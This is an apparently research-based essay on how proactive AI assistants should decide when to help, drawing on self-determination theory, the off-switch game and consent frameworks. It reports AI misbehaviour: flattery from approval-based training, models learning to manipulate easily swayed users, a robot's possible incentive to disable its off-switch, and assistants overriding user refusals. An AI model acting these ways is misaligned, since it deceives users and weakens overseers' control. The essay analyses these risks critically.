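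A single value of *n* wouldn't suit every intervention anyway. *HALO* (2026), an evaluation of proactive agents based on human ratings, compared two pairs of models at the same moments in the same scenarios. In each pair, one model stepped in 27 to 29 percentage points more often than the other. Raters found the more active Qwen model's decisions acceptable 14 points more often than its partner's, but the more active Gemini model's decisions acceptable 15 points less often. The extra interventions seem to have been welcome in the first pair but not in the second.

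It isn't clear that *n* should apply to help the user wanted. If it applies only to unwanted help, a value of 4 raises the threshold to 0.5 instead of 0.625. But SDT gives some reason to apply it to wanted help too, because the analyst may want a better table and still lose the part of the job she enjoyed.

The rule also depends heavily on whether asking, like acting, carries a penalty for frustrating the user's needs. If the penalty is 4 for acting and zero for asking, the assistant should never act without asking, however sure it is. If the penalties are equal, as the self-threat ratings in Harari and Amir's experiment would suggest, the probability at which the assistant should switch from asking to acting doesn't change. The only effect is then that the assistant should wait more often, at any probability up to 0.56.

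Recent research hasn't filled the gap. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (Tao An, 2026) surveys work on when always-on assistants should step in. Researchers who studied interruptions between 1999 and 2017 modelled the downsides carefully but had no assistant that could do much. Those now working on capable agents have returned to only some of the downsides, such as false alarms, cognitive load, social violations and computing use, and thwarted needs aren't among them.

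*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that steps in only if the probability that the user will accept its help is at least *F* / (*F* + *q* × *M*), where *F* is the penalty for a false alarm, *M* is the penalty for a missed chance to help, and *q* is the probability that the user needs help. If the penalties are 6 and 10 and the user certainly needs help, the threshold is 0.375. According to a panel of AI judges, the model trained this way missed about 1% of the chances to help, and 23% of its interventions were false alarms, compared with 26% and 27% for the same model without the training. The training clearly helped, but the designer chooses both penalties, and the agent predicts whether users will accept help, which people sometimes do out of guilt or habit.

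*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), a position paper on programming assistants, uses a similar formula. It suggests estimating how disruptive it would be to interrupt a programmer from signals such as her editing rhythm, idle time, calendar and recently dismissed suggestions. These are reasonable signs of whether she is busy, but they don't show whether she wants to find a bug herself.

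Researchers could probably measure part of *n*. An points out that mobile health apps already learn when to step in by randomising the decision and measuring a validated outcome soon afterwards, but that general-purpose assistants have no agreed outcome to measure. Need satisfaction is an obvious candidate. An assistant could randomly withhold some of its unrequested help, and researchers could compare how people felt that evening and what they could do alone a month later. To turn the result into *n*, someone would still have to decide how much need satisfaction an hour of saved work is worth.

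LookOut's users could decide this themselves by setting either the utilities or the thresholds, which would respect their autonomy. But according to SDT, a user could sincerely set *n* to zero and still be worse off for it.

### Why an unsure assistant should let her decide

One argument for yielding doesn't require *n*. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or stop it.

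Suppose the assistant could replace the analyst's third section. Doing so would have a 0.7 probability of benefiting her by 10 and a 0.3 probability of harming her by 15.

| What the assistant does | If the change is good (0.7) | If the change is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and lets her decide | 10 | 0, because she refuses | 7 |

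Deferring is worth 4.5 more than acting, which is the expected loss that her refusal prevents (0.3 × 15). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This is because her choice gives the robot free information, which can't make a rational decision worse.

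The argument assumes that the analyst is good at choosing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. The analyst can also misjudge a proposal. If she judges it correctly with probability *c*, deferring is worth 11.5 × *c* − 4.5, which is better than acting without asking only if *c* is above about 0.61. If she approves everything without reading it, deferring is worth 2.5, the same as acting, but requires an extra click from her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

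A developer who relies only on the off-switch argument has less reason to let the analyst decide as the assistant becomes more certain. If the probability that the rewrite is bad falls from 0.3 to 0.01, deferring gains only 0.15, so asking her isn't worthwhile if the burden on her exceeds that. SDT doesn't imply this, because the analyst's need to act willingly doesn't shrink as her assistant becomes more accurate, and her sense of competence may suffer more.

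The argument also assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. An assistant that reads all the analyst's documents and email has many other sources.

A developer could include her needs in the 10 and the 15, since these numbers are supposed to cover everything that matters to her. The game would then include autonomy and competence, but it would still be missing the same number.

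### Can a large benefit outweigh a refusal?

Suppose the analyst has told the assistant to leave her commentary alone, and its developer represents this by raising *n* to 8. The threshold rises to 14/16, or 0.875. If the assistant puts the probability that she would like a rewrite at 0.9, it rewrites the commentary even though she has said no. Setting *n* to 10 would prevent this rewrite. But if the assistant thought a good rewrite was worth 30 to her instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 16/36, or 0.44, with *n* still at 10. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh any fixed value of *n*.

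The alternative is to treat a refusal as a constraint, which removes the action from the options before any weighing starts. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat permission in general this way, saying it "cannot be only a soft penalty". In their framework, the assistant keeps a ledger of what the user has allowed, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent or withdrawal changes the ledger, so accepting three rewrites in a row doesn't give permission for a fourth. The assistant may take only actions that the ledger permits and that have a low enough risk of severe harm. It can usually still ask for permission it doesn't have, and it still weighs the burden of interruptions and questions.

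SDT supports the constraint only partly. Overruling someone who has said no clearly thwarts their autonomy, and the theory predicts that this will do harm. But it doesn't predict that the harm will always outweigh the benefit, so taken alone it would favour a very large *n*. The better reasons for a constraint are practical. By refusing, the analyst has disagreed with the assistant's estimate of what she would like, so that estimate is a poor reason to overrule her. She also can't rely on her refusal if the assistant can overrule it whenever it is confident enough.

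*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms that sit outside the agent's own reasoning and that it can't tamper with. This is stricter because the assistant doesn't get to weigh the command to stop. It would also have let Summer Yue stop her agent without running to the computer.

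Some evidence suggests that people mind when an agent ignores an instruction, even if nothing goes wrong. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had 30 people read week-long logs of imaginary users and their agents. In one log, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On day 2, the agent asks first. On day 4, it adds a session and a reminder without asking, in a free slot and without mistakes. Readers' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a 5-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to asking.

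In logs where the agent asked, then didn't, then asked again, average trust fell from 4.43 to 3.43, although readers rated the last action as appropriate. One said of a similar agent, "I do not think there was any major harm in the end", but trusted it less. These are reactions to other people's agents, and trust isn't the same as need satisfaction. Still, the results suggest that if an assistant overrules a refusal, the user may turn down its help later, even if the assistant turns out to be right.

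Current agents often go further than the user wants, or not far enough. Oh and colleagues also built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with 10 scenarios that each last 7 to 10 days, and tested nine models in 23 configurations. The best model, Claude Opus 5, went exactly as far as the simulated user wanted only 52% of the time. AI judges still rated it highly for trustworthiness, apparently because its work was good.

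Oh and colleagues nevertheless combine task capability, timing and trust in a weighted sum, without specifying the weights. Under that formula, a capable enough agent could make up for ignoring what its users told it.

### A candidate rule

The conditions that SDT describes, together with the constraint on refusals, suggest a four-step rule. The assistant would check the steps in order and stop at the first that applies. Nobody has tested this rule, and the last step still depends on *n*.

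1. If she has refused this help, or this kind of help, don't give it. The assistant may mention a new fact once, but shouldn't argue.
2. If she has asked for the help or delegated it, give it within the scope she set, without making her approve each part of a job she wanted to hand over.
3. If she has said that she wants to do the task herself or learn how to do it, leave the work to her. Offer at most a hint that she can ignore.
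4. Otherwise, compare *p* with the threshold, and set the threshold higher for work she is likely to think of as her own. Use the least intrusive help that would do the job, and get her approval before doing anything she couldn't reverse.

At every step, the assistant should give its reasons, avoid pressure and stay just as friendly when the user says no. It should often wait to help if it can. In another part of Oh and colleagues' study, people accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with their ongoing work, but accepted help prepared while they were away 98% of the time, even when it needed correcting the next morning.

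Someone starting from SDT could also organise the assistant's behaviour by role. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) does this in a blueprint for AI in augmented and virtual reality, drawing on SDT and a theory of how brains reduce uncertainty. It requires that users can endorse, contest and override what the AI does, and it gives the AI nine roles. As a Tutor, the AI guides a beginner step by step and gives less guidance as she improves. As an Agentic Worker, it proposes a plan, waits for approval and can undo its work. Because the roles have names, a user can tell it to "stop advising, just execute".

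Piumsomboon presents the claims behind the blueprint as hypotheses for others to test. Several roles can be active at once, and Piumsomboon expects they may interfere with each other, so a designer would still need to decide which takes priority. The ordered rule at least sets that priority, so it can also get cases wrong.

### A learner, a chore, an error and a refusal

On Monday, the computing student who has to match people with hostel beds tells the assistant she wants to work out the program herself. By Thursday she has been stuck for 40 minutes, and the assistant estimates a 0.9 probability that she would accept a finished solution. It should write the program under the threshold rule, even with *n* = 4, but under step 3 it should withhold the solution and at most mark the line where her program goes wrong. Step 3 gives the better answer if she is to learn anything, although some beginners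 won't know what to do with a hint.

At midnight she types "just write it". She has now asked for the help, so step 2 applies. She was calmer when she chose on Monday, and that choice may be closer to her values, but the midnight choice is more recent, and she may know more about the deadline by then. SDT ties autonomy to what a person endorses, but it doesn't settle which endorsement counts when a momentary choice conflicts with a considered one. The off-switch game doesn't settle this either, because it involves only one decision.

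One of Piumsomboon's imaginary students, Brooke, has agreed in advance to an extra confirmation before gaming late on weekdays. The computing student could agree to something similar. The assistant would then remind her once of the considered choice she made on Monday, but still write the program if she wanted it. If she had never agreed to a reminder, the assistant should probably write the program, because lecturing her at midnight is more likely to make her feel guilty than help her learn.

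The analyst's 300 expense lines are an easier case, because she asked for the labelling and under step 2 the assistant should do it. Next quarter is harder, because another 280 lines arrive and she hasn't mentioned them. Her original request could have meant "label these" or "labelling is your job now". By Tang and colleagues' standard, being pleased last time doesn't give the assistant permission to label the new lines. The assistant should ask once whether to take over the labelling from now on, and record her answer where she can change it.

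Suppose the analyst is about to submit a grant application on a website that doesn't allow corrections. The form lists 412 beds, and the assistant notices that this leaves out the 14 at Elm Street. She hasn't asked it to check anything, so step 4 applies. If the figure is a mistake, catching it is worth 100 to her. If she left the beds out on purpose, a short pause sets her back by 1. The threshold for pausing is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01. If the pause also sets back her needs by 4 (*n* = 4), the threshold rises only to 5/101, or about 0.05, so the size of *n* hardly matters when an error would be this serious.

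The assistant should therefore hold the form briefly, tell her about Elm Street and let her submit it anyway if she wants to. It shouldn't correct the figure itself, because she may know that the funder doesn't count those beds. Piumsomboon's Coach role is similarly limited and steps in only when performance falls below a safety or quality threshold.

But if she switched off all unasked help last month, step 1 forbids even the pause. She was probably thinking of comments on her prose, not warnings about forms she can't correct. Letting the assistant work out what she meant would be risky, because it could explain away almost any refusal that way. She should make the exception herself, and the software could ask her, when she switches off unasked help, whether she still wants warnings before irreversible steps.

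The rule fails outright in the last case. The analyst asks the assistant to email a spreadsheet of bed numbers to 40 local organisations. The file has a hidden sheet listing the names and room numbers of residents, some of whom are hiding from violent partners. The assistant offers to remove the sheet, but she is late for a meeting, so she tells it to send the file as it is. Under step 1, the assistant would leave the sheet in, and under step 2, it would send the email. Sending it is clearly wrong, but the analyst's own needs don't explain why. The residents have the same three needs as she does, but SDT has no principle for weighing one person's autonomy against harm to another, and physical safety isn't one of the three needs.

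So the rule needs a first step that prevents serious harm to other people. That step could make the others irrelevant if the assistant overruled users whenever it predicted that someone might be worse off. It would be safer for the assistant to respect her decision about the spreadsheet and leave the file alone, but refuse to carry out the harm by sending the email. The charity, which is responsible for the residents, should also decide in advance which harms count. Tang and colleagues allow for this by treating escalations that a protocol requires separately, as cases where staying silent isn't an option. The charity could, for example, require the assistant to alert its data protection officer.

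Most effects on other people are much smaller. The form that the manager at Elm Street has to fill in for the assistant is only a nuisance. Piumsomboon would require everyone in a group to opt in to tools that display how the group is interacting. Requiring this for every form would give each colleague a veto over how the analyst works, which seems excessive, but the manager seems to deserve some say. SDT can predict how the manager will feel about the form, but it doesn't settle who should get their way.

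### Trading one need for another

Even when only the analyst is affected, her needs can conflict. A reminder to ring her colleagues, for example, might help her stay close to them but feel like nagging. To calculate *n* then, the assistant would need weights for autonomy, competence and relatedness, which SDT doesn't provide. Piumsomboon argues that the weights differ between cultures and leaves it to users and communities to act on their own values.

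The theory claims that all three needs are essential, which may be a reason to avoid a weighted sum. If nobody can thrive without autonomy, no amount of competence can make up for having none. A rule based on this claim would set a minimum for each need and allow trade-offs only above it. Tang and colleagues do something similar for interruptions, questions and loss of privacy. Their assistant weighs all three when it makes a decision, but also has a limit for each that it may not exceed over time.

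A budget would help with harm that builds up slowly. The analyst loses almost no practice when the assistant tidies one table. But if it does every small job for a year, she may have little left to be good at, even though a rule that considered each job separately could have approved them all.

The minimums are hard to set because the workplace studies of whether the needs are necessary didn't produce a level that a developer could use in an assistant. The developer would be guessing at numbers again, though the analyst may find it easier to say how much of her job she wants to keep than to put a value on every edit.

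## What happens when an assistant is trained to satisfy the needs?

Instead of guessing how much weight to give autonomy or competence, a developer could train the assistant on users' own reports. The assistant would help people in slightly different ways, they would rate how free, capable and connected they felt, and training would reinforce whatever raised the ratings. But this would also reinforce ways of raising the ratings that do nothing to satisfy users' needs.

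### From a rating to a reward

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies usually use human feedback to shape a model's behaviour. A company first trains a language model on a very large amount of text. It then collects people's judgements of the model's replies and trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. Finally, it adjusts the first model so that its replies get high predicted scores. Companies now also train on other material, such as examples generated from documents like Anthropic's constitution, but human feedback is still central.

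To train for competence, the company that makes the analyst's assistant could ask her after each job how capable she felt, from 1 to 5, and train the preference model on answers from thousands of people like her. The reward is then a prediction of her answer, so her competence affects the reward only through that answer.

Suppose she has written a weak paragraph, and the assistant can reply with a hint or with praise. The hint improves her writing and raises her rating by 0.2 on average, because some people enjoy the puzzle and others feel criticised. The praise leaves her writing as it was and raises her rating by 0.5. As long as few assistants praise people without reason, those that give good hints will have higher ratings, and the questionnaire will look like a fair measure of competence. Once the company trains the assistant on the questionnaire, it will move towards praise, which raises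 ratings two and a half times as much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working when it becomes a target.

### What the questionnaires ask

How easily the ratings go wrong depends partly on the questionnaire. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* (Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues, 2024) found 31 original scales for psychological needs, 23 of them based on SDT. Most measure only need satisfaction. Others measure need frustration, or what the person's surroundings do to support or thwart the need. The table gives the paper's examples for competence at work, with the last one shortened.

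| | What she feels | What her surroundings do |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the need | "I feel I am very good at the things I do at work" | "People at work tell me I am good at what I do" |
| Bad for the need | "I feel incapable of succeeding in my work tasks" | People keep information from her that would make her more competent |

A developer might prefer to train on the right-hand column, because an assistant controls what it does and not what the user feels. But if the company adapted the statement about the user being told she is good, the assistant could make it true by telling her so every hour. The two columns also don't always match, because, as Kermavnar and colleagues point out, someone whose surroundings leave her free to choose may still do many things she doesn't want to do.

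The most widely used questionnaire is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, which has 24 statements. For each need, four statements are about satisfaction, such as "I feel my choices express who I really am", and four are about frustration. People usually answer about their lives in general, or about a period such as the last two weeks. Because the questions are so broad, an assistant would struggle to influence the answers by flattery, but it would also take a great many users to detect the effect of any change to the assistant.

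*Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* (2024) presents a shorter scale that asks about a particular technology. Researchers reduced a pool of 85 statements to 12, with three each for autonomy, competence, relatedness to other people and relatedness to the technology itself. They tested the statements with 821 people in four studies of a banking chatbot, an exoskeleton for factory work, a voice assistant in a virtual reality game and a rehabilitation robot. The answers grouped as intended in each study, although the researchers left out whichever kind of relatedness didn't suit the exoskeleton or the voice assistant.

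This scale is quick enough to use after a single session, but it would make a poor training target. It measures only satisfaction, partly because the researchers dropped three reverse-worded statements that fitted badly, so it can't record that an assistant has frustrated anyone. About 70% of the participants had only watched a video of the chatbot or robot. One statement about relatedness to other people is that the technology makes the person feel less alone, which a companion app can do without involving anyone else.

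The researchers also compared scores on the 12 statements with people's intention to use the banking chatbot, and found a correlation of 0.73. They didn't compare the scores with well-being, but recommended that future studies do so. *Predicting Technology Acceptance* studied 883 people and a similar banking assistant. It found that need satisfaction explained 70% of the variance in intention to use the assistant, almost as much as how useful and easy to use people thought it was (73%). A company could therefore raise both its need scores and its sales, and take the higher scores as proof that its assistant was good for people.

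### Are satisfaction and frustration separate?

A developer who wants to penalise frustration needs to measure it, and psychologists disagree about whether the 24-statement scale does so. Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales*, analysed eight samples and concluded that it probably doesn't. The satisfaction statements are worded positively and the frustration statements negatively. People tend to answer positive and negative wording differently, whatever the topic, and this alone could make the frustration statements look like they measure a separate factor.

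The scale's history gives this some support. According to Kermavnar and colleagues, an earlier version measured only satisfaction, and half of its statements were negative so that low scores would count as low satisfaction. When researchers later began to treat frustration as distinct, they reused the negative statements to measure it. "I feel incapable" could mean that someone is undermining the analyst, or just that she hasn't been doing well. Like Murphy and colleagues, Payne and Schimmack concluded in 2025 that the scale measures three needs, each running from bad to good.

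In *Basic Psychological Needs Under Constrained Autonomy*, Marsh, Ryan and colleagues (2025) defend the distinction with data from 1,950 Australian school leaders surveyed in one or both of two years. They compared models on several measures of fit. On one of these, where 1 is a perfect fit, a model with six factors (satisfaction and frustration for each of the three needs) scored 0.991. A model with only the three needs scored 0.912, and one with only general satisfaction and general frustration scored 0.798.

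This shows that three simple factors aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out wording as the reason. The three models compared didn't include the obvious rival, a model with three needs plus an effect of negative wording. Marsh and colleagues' other argument is that the two halves predict different things. Frustrated autonomy predicted burnout and wanting to leave the job, while satisfied autonomy predicted commitment and well-being. This is harder to attribute to wording, though wording could account for some of it if the burnout questions were negatively worded too.

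The dispute affects what a company should reward. If each need is a single scale from bad to good, measuring satisfaction is enough. If frustration is separate, an assistant could pressure the analyst about her clarity score, praise her afterwards, and still score perfectly on a satisfaction scale. Researchers sometimes reverse the frustration scores and combine them with the satisfaction scores into one total, as in *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students*. This is reasonable for describing how students are doing, but as a reward it would let enough praise make up for any amount of pressure. Until psychologists settle the matter, it seems safer to keep the two scores separate and limit frustration.

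### How the score can rise without the need

Praise is the simplest case, and there is good evidence that training on approval encourages it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

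Averages can hide worse behaviour. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into approving. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A company that looked at its average need scores, or tested the assistant on typical users, would probably have missed this.

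Later work suggests that real users also approve of some replies that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among the conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes ranked the riskier reply higher. Sharma and colleagues note that this approval could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, not just short-sightedness.

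None of these systems were trained on questionnaires about psychological needs. Asking users whether they agree with a statement such as "I feel capable at what I do" is better than asking for a thumbs-up, but training on their answers would still reward an assistant for praising users if praise makes them feel capable. In the experiment on AI explanations by Buçinca and colleagues, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

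Hidden steering is the equivalent problem for autonomy, since the contented but manipulated analyst would rate her autonomy highly. If users feel pushed when an assistant argues openly for "lower demand", but not when it lists three explanations and leaves out the repairs, then training it on both sales and felt autonomy will tend to make it give the list. Adding felt autonomy to the reward then makes the assistant more deceptive, because it removes the influence that users would have noticed.

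The easiest way for an assistant to score well on relatedness is to get the user attached to it. The companion app that keeps the analyst from ringing her sister would score well on relatedness to the technology and on making her feel less alone. To detect that she was losing touch with other people, the company would have to measure her contact with them, and might have to wait months.

Delayed measures, such as testing what the analyst can write alone after a month, would help with all three needs. But they are slow and expensive, and training requires many judgements. A sensible compromise would be to train on something else and use the delayed measures to decide whether the assistant is fit to release. This only reduces the problem, because a company that keeps adjusting its assistant until it passes is training on the delayed measures too.

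### Motivated to use the app

Designers can make the same mistake without any machine learning. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff, 2024) reviewed 15 papers that applied SDT to technologies for changing behaviour, such as apps for exercising more or spending less time online. The papers contained 50 suggestions for features, 11 to support autonomy, 22 to support competence and 17 to support relatedness.

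Most of the papers considered the needs, but few considered internalisation. They tended to use SDT to make the technology enjoyable, often with game-like features. If someone runs because the app is fun, she may stop running when she gets bored with it or the company shuts it down. She may also pursue the wrong thing, for example by cheating the step counter or exercising through an injury to keep a streak going.

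Alberts and colleagues give a plausible reason for this. Designers want people to keep using the product, and use is easy to count. An earlier survey of behaviour-change apps found that the most common feature was reminders, which also bring people back to the app. The results are poor even by the designers' own measure, since another study found that people uninstalled about 53% of health apps within 30 days. Pressure can also backfire. One person who had asked for help using Facebook less found the reminders so intrusive that she wanted to stay on it "just out of spite".

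This small review covers research papers that mostly describe designs, not how users fared years later, so it can't show how common the mistake is among commercial products. It does show that people can use the language of SDT and still make the mistake. If the analyst uses an assistant to get better at commentary, she will need it less as she improves, and a company that measures success by weekly use would count her progress as a failure.

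### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

If feelings are too easy to influence, a company could score what the assistant does instead. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future through her actions. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies by deducting points from ten.

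| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves something crucial out of a request | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
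| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. But the differences between the models suggest that such behaviour doesn't improve automatically as models do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% for social boundaries, and its Claude 4 models only 12% to 24%. Anthropic's models also had the best results overall but the worst for value manipulation, so training that supports one behaviour doesn't necessarily support the rest.

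A flattered user can't raise these scores, which is an advantage over questionnaires. The scoring also agreed fairly well with people's judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average of the human raters, while individual raters scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. But Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimise for the scores. In the learning tests, a model loses seven points for giving the final answer and four for not asking guiding questions. Those deductions are fair when the user has asked not to be told the answer, but a model trained to avoid them might also start quizzing the analyst when she only wants a total.

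Some of the tests conflict with SDT, because a person can willingly ask someone else to make an important decision, yet a model would lose points on the benchmark for agreeing. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for such decisions after a single message. That seems right for quitting a job, but the objection is to the quality of the advice as much as to any loss of autonomy. Each test is also a single exchange, so the benchmark can't detect dependence that builds up over months.

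### What happens in real conversations

In a study largely by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

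The most common severe cases involved potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies or relatives were plotting against them. Personal topics were riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and sent them word for word.

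Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm, such as people acting on a false belief or regretting a message because "it wasn't me". Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. More than 95% of the rating model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale, so the model may be less accurate than it sounds.

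Their definition handles the manipulated analyst better than a measure of felt autonomy does, because her false belief about why the beds fell counts against the assistant even if she is content. It also allows willing dependence, since deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. But it protects competence less. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so an assistant could take over most of what she is good at without disempowering her, even though SDT predicts that she would be worse off.

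A company could use the same ratings as a penalty in training. This would penalise flattery that a questionnaire rewards, but the ratings mostly measure risk. Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to draft an awkward email to the manager at Elm Street. A rater who doesn't know her could find a draft that says exactly what she means as risky as one that says something she'll regret. An assistant that avoided the penalty by refusing to draft personal messages would be unhelpful to people who find them hard to write.

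### Empowerment as a target

An assistant could also be trained to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much her actions can affect later states of the world. This approach doesn't rely on feelings or on judgements about good behaviour. Researchers first designed artificial agents to seek their own empowerment. *AvE* (2020) proposed training an assistant to increase the human's empowerment instead, so that she could reach her goal more easily even if the assistant didn't know what it was.

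The definition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *A* be the sequence of actions she takes over the next *n* steps, and *S* the state those steps lead to. Then

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. Her empowerment is the largest value this can take, over all the ways she might choose her actions from where she is now.

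Suppose she can put the sections of her report in eight different orders, and each leads to a different report. If she is equally likely to pick each order, the outcome is uncertain by log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 bits. Her empowerment falls to 1 bit if the assistant fits every report into one of two layouts, and to zero if it forces every report into the same template.

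*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, a version based on how the person actually behaves rather than everything she could do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to text. The influence of her next words on the finished document can't exceed the uncertainty about what those words will be, so she loses little influence when the assistant writes words that another language model can easily predict. If that model gives the word "beds" a probability of 0.95, the estimated uncertainty is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. If it gives "repairs" a probability of 0.05 as the reason the beds fell, the estimate is about 4.3 bits. The assistant would then fill in "beds" and leave the reason to her, which is close to what she wants.

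Measuring the analyst's empowerment avoids some faults of the questionnaires, because praise can't raise it and a locked template or a deleted file lowers it. But having more control isn't the same as acting willingly. If she has to approve 300 expense labels, each click can change the outcome, so the job gives her up to 300 bits of empowerment. If she delegates the labelling and can take it back, the original measure stays the same, because she could still have as much influence. Her effective empowerment is lower, because she now does almost nothing that affects the labels. Yet delegation is better according to SDT, since she never wanted to make those decisions.

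Choices that follow from firm values also add nothing to effective empowerment. If the analyst always tells the trustees the truth about bad news, her decision to do so is completely predictable, so it contributes zero bits, even though it is one of the choices that are most her own.

The two measures also don't depend on whether she can get what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites an example in which someone randomly rearranges the keys of an assistive device. Each key still has a definite effect, so the amount of information passing from the user's commands to the next state doesn't change. But she can't use the device until she works out the new arrangement.

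The manipulated analyst's case shows that the measure depends little on the content of the options. With three explanations to choose from, her choice measures log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Adding the true explanation, about the repairs, would raise this to 2 bits, but so would adding a fourth false one.

### What simulated users can show

A company could also train the assistant on preferences about when and how to help, before it has any data on a particular user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 1,000 people with backgrounds matched to census data. Each persona went through a week of daily activities with a proactive assistant. The researchers sorted the personas' preferences into five categories: when to step in, which kinds of task matter most, how much control to keep, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to different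 settings.

They trained the assistant on the simulated conversations, then adapted it to each user by adjusting the model's internal activity in response to simple feedback. The adjustment happens on the user's device and doesn't require retraining. In the simulations, this method worked about as well as standard training on human feedback. In a separate study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's replies, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions.

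Simulating users has several advantages. Early mistakes can make people switch off proactive help permanently, but a badly timed interruption doesn't harm a simulated user. Developers can also test rare situations thousands of times without collecting anyone's private data. For preferences such as "always ask before purchases over $50", a language model was probably trained on enough human opinions to produce a reasonable range.

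It is much less clear whether simulated users can show anything about needs. SDT researchers test a need by comparing how people fare when it is met and when it isn't, but a persona only produces text about how it feels. A simulated analyst can't lose her skill at commentary over a year unless someone programs the loss in, and then the result depends on the programmer's assumption. Language models have also presumably been trained on a good deal of writing about SDT, so if a persona complains that an assistant has undermined its autonomy, the complaint may repeat the theory without confirming it.

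The human participants could in principle have provided independent evidence. But a flattering assistant would probably also increase satisfaction, trust and comfort, so a study of participants' needs would have to follow them for longer and test what they could still do without the assistant.

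## Does a learned system have intrinsic motivation in the theory's sense?

A working assistant can produce the same kind of complaint as a simulated user. Suppose the analyst undoes another rewrite, and her assistant replies that it was enjoying the report and is discouraged to lose the work. If the assistant has the needs SDT describes, she has a reason to press undo less often. AI researchers use the term "intrinsic motivation" for a family of training methods, some of them inspired by SDT, so it might even seem that engineers have deliberately built something with such needs.

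### What the theory assumes

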